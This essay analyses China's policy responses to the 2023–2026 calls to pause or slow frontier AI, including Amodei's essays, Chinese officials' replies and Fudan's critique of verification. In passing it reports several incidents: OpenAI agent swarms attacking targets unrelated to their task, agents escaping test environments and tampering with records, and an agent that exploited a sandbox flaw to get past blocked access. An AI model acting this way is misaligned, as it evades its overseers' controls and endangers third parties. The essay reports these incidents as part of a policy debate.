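Voluntary safety efforts have had mixed results. Around the time of DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025, sixteen Chinese companies made safety commitments similar to those that companies from around the world had made in Seoul the year before. But only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety test results with any release over the past year, according to a Concordia AI count cited in a Jewish World Review column. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* describes a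 higher standard, set by the Shanghai AI Lab working with Concordia AI, that requires developers to test for extreme-risk capabilities before release.

Concordia AI also runs its own tests of frontier models. AI Safety in China reported that Concordia's results for the first quarter of 2026 showed safeguards against misuse improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. By August, Concordia's risk indices had risen severalfold. These results are a problem for the policy of governing while developing, which works if safety improves at roughly the same pace as capability. At most, the safeguards against misuse were keeping pace.

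Some companies have nevertheless started to limit their releases. AI Safety in China covered a staged release of the model GLM-5.3 in September 2026 and Moonshot's curbs on Kimi's hacking abilities in October. Kendra Schaefer, an analyst at the consultancy Trivium China, thinks China's tighter rules and willingness to slow model releases make sense if the AI race will take a decade to decide. The 2023 letter, however, asked for a delay in training models, not in releasing them.

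### How steady is the balance?

Singer and Sheehan's history suggests that "equal weight" describes an average more than a constant policy. They argue that China's leaders loosen control over technology when they feel behind and tighten it when they feel strong. From 2017 to early 2020, the state invested heavily and regulated little. From 2020 to late 2022, when it was confident in Chinese facial recognition and the economy was rebounding, it cracked down on technology companies and wrote its first rules for algorithms. Then ChatGPT showed that China had fallen behind, just as economic growth dropped to 3.1%, and regulators loosened control. The softened rules of July 2023 belong to this third period.

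The pattern fits the facts well, but it rests on only three periods. Confidence and growth rose and fell together in all of them, so it's hard to tell which one moved policy. Since DeepSeek's success they have diverged for the first time, with strong AI companies in a weak economy. Singer and Sheehan sensibly decline to predict the result. Since they wrote, China has added rules on AI companions, guidelines on agents and two more editions of the framework. It has also added an AI clause to the Cybersecurity Law, but the clause creates no binding duties for developers. This looks like a modest turn towards control, mostly through non-binding measures.

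Even a sharp turn wouldn't necessarily slow the training of frontier models, because Singer and Sheehan mainly describe control over information and companies. But their account helps explain the reception of the pause letter. It arrived when China's leaders had just discovered that they were behind and badly needed growth, and youth unemployment would reach 21.3% that June. A request to pause might have sounded less like a request to stay behind in 2021, when the same government was confident enough to cripple whole industries.

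## How China answered the calls of 2025 and 2026 to slow down

Zhou Hongyi had dismissed the 2023 letter partly because Chinese companies were two years behind GPT-4. That reason no longer held when the next calls for restraint came. The Global Times article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cites a Stanford University index that put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. A slowdown would now affect China directly. Chinese officials criticised the Americans who proposed one and defended further development, but they did not clearly reject a joint slowdown. None of them used 因噎废食 in the published accounts of their answers.

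### What the calls asked for

An open letter in 2025 called for a temporary "prohibition" on developing superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in every respect. It concerned a kind of system nobody had yet built, whereas the 2023 letter would have stopped the next generation of ordinary models.

On 4 June 2026 the American AI company Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, a report on recursive self-improvement. According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026), Anthropic wanted developers to set up a coordinated, verifiable way to slow down or pause if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage. The company thought it would be good for the world "to have the option", but it did not ask anyone to stop immediately.

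On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) asked companies to slow down, though he wrote that "pacing does not mean halting". His reasons were that AI was increasingly building its own successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that summer on targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. His plan was to start with independent evaluators working inside each company, then have companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and finally coordinate globally.

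He also explained that he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little from studying them. By 2026, he thought researchers could learn a great deal from the models about what goes wrong. This is a good answer to the worry that labs would waste a pause, but it also implies that some of the Chinese critics of 2023 had a point.

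In November he outlined American legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Yet Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that the benefits were great, that he believed AI could be built safely, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. His argument is very close to the idiom's, with China as the rival that makes stopping dangerous.

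### What officials replied

On 14 September, a reporter asked Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, about Amodei's essay, citing both the call for companies to slow down and Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American security. According to Xinhua, Guo replied that spreading "threat narratives" and engaging in confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt the global governance of AI. He didn't say whether slowing down was a good idea.

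The Global Times translated "threat narratives" (威胁叙事) as "fear-mongering", which sounds like a dismissal of warnings about AI, but the Chinese phrase could just as well mean stories that portray China as a threat. The newspaper has presented the remark both ways. Qi's article treats it as a response to the "slow down" narrative, while Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) connects it to Amodei's claim about national security. Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) also read Guo as answering the demand to hold China back. That reading fits better with what he said next.

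The following day a reporter asked Guo to elaborate and to assess the risk of people using AI to make biological weapons. In Xinhua's report, he did not discuss biological weapons specifically. He said that the faster AI advances, the more precisely governments must regulate it and the more promptly they must improve measures against loss of control. He pointed to Framework 3.0, published the day before, and said that a few countries or companies could hardly produce an effective solution alone. China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel.

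Guo and Amodei agree that safeguards have to keep up with AI, but Guo takes the speed of AI as given and wants regulators to work faster, while Amodei wants developers to work more slowly until the safeguards are ready. Guo's approach depends on regulators being able to speed up whenever they need to. That is quite a lot to assume, since China still lacks routine tests for something as basic as hidden backdoors.

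Chen Gang, the Communist Party secretary of Guangxi, which borders Vietnam, came closer to the idiom than any other official. On 17 September he hosted a meeting of AI ministers from China and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Meng Yaxu reported on the news site ifeng that Chen told them "we cannot give up developing AI because there are risks" and must learn to use both the accelerator and the brake. The ministers made the quoted statement one of their five points of consensus.

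This restates 因噎废食 in plain modern Chinese. Chen was also answering a proposal that nobody had made, since Amodei wanted to keep training models and even the 2025 letter concerned only superintelligence. Chen had a regional interest too, because Guangxi hopes to take AI developed in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, adapt it and sell it across South-East Asia. Many of the buyers are short of technology, money and trained people, so they really would lose a lot by abandoning AI. They would lose much less if frontier development slowed, because they could go on adapting existing models.

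### Could a joint pause work?

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had published a far more detailed critique in June, two weeks after Anthropic's report. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) combines objections to a pause with separate objections to Anthropic.

Verification is the most serious obstacle to a pause. A company can train a model inside a private data centre, which is harder to inspect than a missile silo, and outsiders can hardly detect a better algorithm. Anthropic admitted that verifying a pause would be harder than verifying nuclear arms control. The Fudan researchers add that there is no common standard or independent inspection body, and that American companies increasingly work on classified military networks.

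Amodei's embedded evaluators would partly solve the problem, because with the access of ordinary employees they could notice algorithmic progress that nobody could infer from counting chips. But it is hard to imagine Beijing letting American evaluators into DeepSeek, or Washington letting Chinese evaluators into a military contractor. Each government would probably have to trust evaluators it had no part in choosing, or the two would have to agree on a neutral body.

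The Fudan researchers also argue that AI changes too quickly for a treaty. Anthropic had cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, a Cold War agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, as a precedent. Missiles changed slowly, whereas developers might release several generations of AI models before negotiators finished their work. This is true, but it is at least as serious a problem for governing AI while developing it. Regulators writing ordinary rules also have to keep up with new models, and a pause is one of the few measures that would stop the technology from changing while they work.

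Their third objection is that AI development is spread across thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups that no one can control. This would be a strong argument against stopping all AI research, but it is much weaker against pausing frontier development, because of the computing power required. The Shanghai news site The Paper reported that Anthropic had signed computing deals worth $517 billion in eleven months, for 14.8 gigawatts of capacity. Few start-ups could do anything similar, let alone in secret. Smaller developers might still catch up during a long pause as algorithms improved, so dispersal limits how long a pause would be useful more than it prevents one from starting.

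Anthropic had already answered the objection that competitors would keep advancing. It said that a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less for that reason, and proposed that well-resourced laboratories in several countries stop under the same conditions, with effective verification. The Fudan researchers report these terms fairly and infer that both the United States and China would have to take part.

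These conditions would prevent the damaging, useless pause that objectors fear. They also make it easy for everyone to carry on while waiting for the others to stop. On 9 June, five days after its report, Anthropic released two powerful new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Fudan researchers call this inconsistent with its appeal. Strictly speaking it wasn't, since Anthropic had never offered to stop alone, but a company that never intended to slow down could have acted the same way.

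### Does it matter who is asking?

Much of the Chinese criticism concerns Anthropic's motives. The Fudan researchers point out that Anthropic filed draft papers for a stock market listing, at a valuation close to $1 trillion, three days before its June report. By September, the Global Times was pointing out that Amodei's essay had appeared the day after news of plans to raise $100 billion. In the Global Times article *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, argued that companies gain by making AI look more powerful and dangerous than it is, because investors and politicians then treat them as "strategic infrastructure".

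The Fudan researchers also doubt Anthropic's neutrality because of its work for American national security. The company refuses to let its model Claude conduct mass surveillance of Americans or control fully autonomous weapons, but these limits still allow much foreign intelligence work. The Fudan analysis cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic sent six engineers to help the National Security Agency use its model and design offensive cyber operations. A Chinese official would have good reason to refuse a safety inspection run by such a company.

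Motives matter more when people have to take a claim on trust. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, and outsiders have good reason to examine that figure carefully when the company is about to sell shares. But the case for a pause doesn't rest on Anthropic's word alone. Zeng Yi was making it in 2023, when he had no company to take public. Opponents of a pause can have commercial motives too. The Paper reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, opposed the slowdown. He said that companies can have both innovation and safety, and should run ahead as fast as possible, pausing if a product proves unsafe. His position is very close to China's official formula.

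Some of the suspicions are so flexible that no behaviour could disprove them. The American investor Michael Burry, whom The Paper quotes at length, saw the talk of danger as hype for share offerings and the talk of a slowdown as cover for the companies' slowing growth, since they appeared to be postponing those offerings. On this view the talk is self-serving whether a company lists or waits. The experts in Qi's article likewise argue that Americans who want to slow AI and Americans who reject any moratorium are both trying to contain China. If so, an American's view of a slowdown is no evidence of whether they want to contain China.

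Liu Dian of Fudan's China Institute argued that audits and compulsory tests would slow later entrants more than the leading companies, because only the leaders can afford them. This is a better point, and it holds even if everyone at Anthropic is sincere. Lawmakers could exempt small developers, but that wouldn't help a Chinese company that had reached the frontier on a smaller budget.

Amodei himself provided the strongest evidence about motive. He urged the United States to keep advanced chips from China and stop Chinese laboratories copying American models, and wrote that such measures would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly". Xiang Ligang, a telecommunications commentator, told the Global Times that this contradicted Amodei's call for cooperation. The two aren't quite contradictory, because a large lead would let American companies slow down without China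 overtaking them. But this approach gives China very little reason to join a slowdown, since Chinese developers would have to accept limits on their speed as well as a shortage of chips, and would fall further behind. Anthropic's June proposal, which set the same conditions for laboratories in every country, was much easier for China to consider.

Even the harshest critics treated loss of control as a real risk. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) quotes an editorial that called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" and warned that excluding China from global AI innovation would increase the risk of losing control. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University accused Amodei of protecting his company's competitive advantage, but in April 2025 Xiao had urged China and the United States to work together on AI's existential risks. A critic could consistently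 want an agreement on these risks while rejecting Amodei's proposal.

### Chinese arguments for slowing down

Two weeks after the Foreign Ministry's first answer, the state-run Economic Daily published a commentary by Gu Yang entitled "Say goodbye to wild growth: slowing AI down is not a bad thing". Gu praised both the American companies' proposal to slow the development of their models and Chinese regulators' decision to tighten stock market listing standards for companies that put AI into robots. Gu wrote that slowing down is not the same as stopping, and that frontier models may already have advanced beyond technical control. As evidence, Gu cited agents that escaped their test environments and tampered with operating records.

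Gu then repeated Guo's sentence about speed and regulation almost word for word, and added that people cannot refuse to develop AI because it carries risk. Gu thus accepted the idiom's point and also welcomed a slowdown, apparently seeing no conflict between the two. Gu's reasons were partly economic, including that a slower race would curb speculative bubbles and wasteful duplication and free money for practical applications. The Chinese measure that Gu praised limits when robot companies can sell shares, not how fast DeepSeek can train its next model.

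Hu Dingkun, writing in Science and Technology Daily on 1 October, left the question open, concluding that neglecting safety and paying it too much attention both seem unwise. His survey of the American debate begins with an OpenAI agent looking for the author of a blog post. When search engines refused it access, the agent exploited a flaw in its closed training environment and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors raised an alarm within 12 minutes, people stepped in three minutes later, and they ended the run after two and a half hours. Hu contrasts the views of Amodei and the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%, with those of Huang and the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun.

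Hu also reports that OpenAI suspended the training of its latest model after the escape, its second such suspension in three months, and that Anthropic halted some of its training for several weeks in September. This is evidence against the telecommunications analyst Ma Jihua's prediction, made to Qi in the Global Times on 16 September, that "no company will actually slow down". These short, separate responses to accidents hardly amount to the coordinated slowdown that Amodei wanted, but they do show that a company can stop a training run and stay in business.

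Zeng Yi had made the most direct case for slowing down in February, when a commentator from People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, interviewed him about superintelligence. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) published excerpts under the heading "Better slow than sorry", with a note that the views were not necessarily its own. Zeng said safety must come first, and developers should not lower guardrails for fear of weakening a model. He said it was "better to slow down a bit" than to risk something irreversible.

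His argument had improved since 2023, when many of his examples were harms that a halt to training would not have prevented. He now put privacy leaks and false information in a separate category, which he thought developers could handle through repeated attack, defence and testing. For these risks he accepted the idiom's assumption that people can learn to be careful as they go. He thought superintelligence was different because even a small mismatch between its goals and human values could become catastrophic, and the current method of training models on human feedback would probably not work on it.

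Zeng also expects superintelligence to be conscious and life-like, and hopes it might develop its own empathy and morality. Many researchers would dispute both ideas, but his case for caution doesn't depend on either, since an unconscious system that people couldn't correct would be just as dangerous. His proposals were rather mild. He favoured slowing down "a bit" and a stronger international institution, and in these excerpts he did not repeat the 2025 letter's demand for a prohibition.

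### Would China agree to a halt?

In its memo of July 2026, MIRI argues that China is willing to coordinate on AI, and supports this with statements by Chinese leaders, diplomats and scientists. Sorted by the policy they support, the main ones look like this:

| Speaker | What the speaker supported | Nearest policy |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, 2026 | Laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Regulation |
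| Premier Li Qiang, 2025 | A global framework with broad consensus, as soon as possible | Regulation |
| Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, 2025 | Robust rules under the UN, to restrain reckless competition | Shared limits |
| Xi Jinping with Joe Biden, 2024 | No AI control over nuclear weapons | A ban on one use |
| Ambassador Zhang Jun, 2023 | The ability to press a stop button | The means to halt |
| Zeng Yi, 2023 | The pause letter, which he signed | A halt |

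Only Zeng's signature supports a halt, and he signed as an individual scientist. He helps lead China's AI safety institute, as do Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, who have also warned about the dangers of superhuman AI. Their roles give people with these worries some access to the government but don't make those worries government policy.

The memo also cites the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which China and other countries agreed that AI should be safe and that addressing its risks requires international cooperation. The United States also signed it, but The Paper reports that in September 2026 President Trump told Huang that fears of AI taking over the world were a hoax. Signing a broad declaration therefore seems to be poor evidence that a government will accept a burdensome restriction three years later.

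MIRI's narrower claim, that China is open to an agreement, is better supported. Neither the statements nor the September answers rule out a joint halt. Guo objected to a few countries or companies acting alone, and Chen objected to giving up AI altogether. Neither objection applies to a temporary, shared limit on the strongest models. But an official who seriously wanted such a limit would eventually have to name China's conditions for accepting it, and none of the officials in the memo does so.

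The two governments have taken one small practical step. In November, Amodei welcomed White House moves to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. To use it, officials on both sides will need a rough shared idea of which incidents are serious enough to report. Negotiators would need a similar understanding before they could agree on when to stop.
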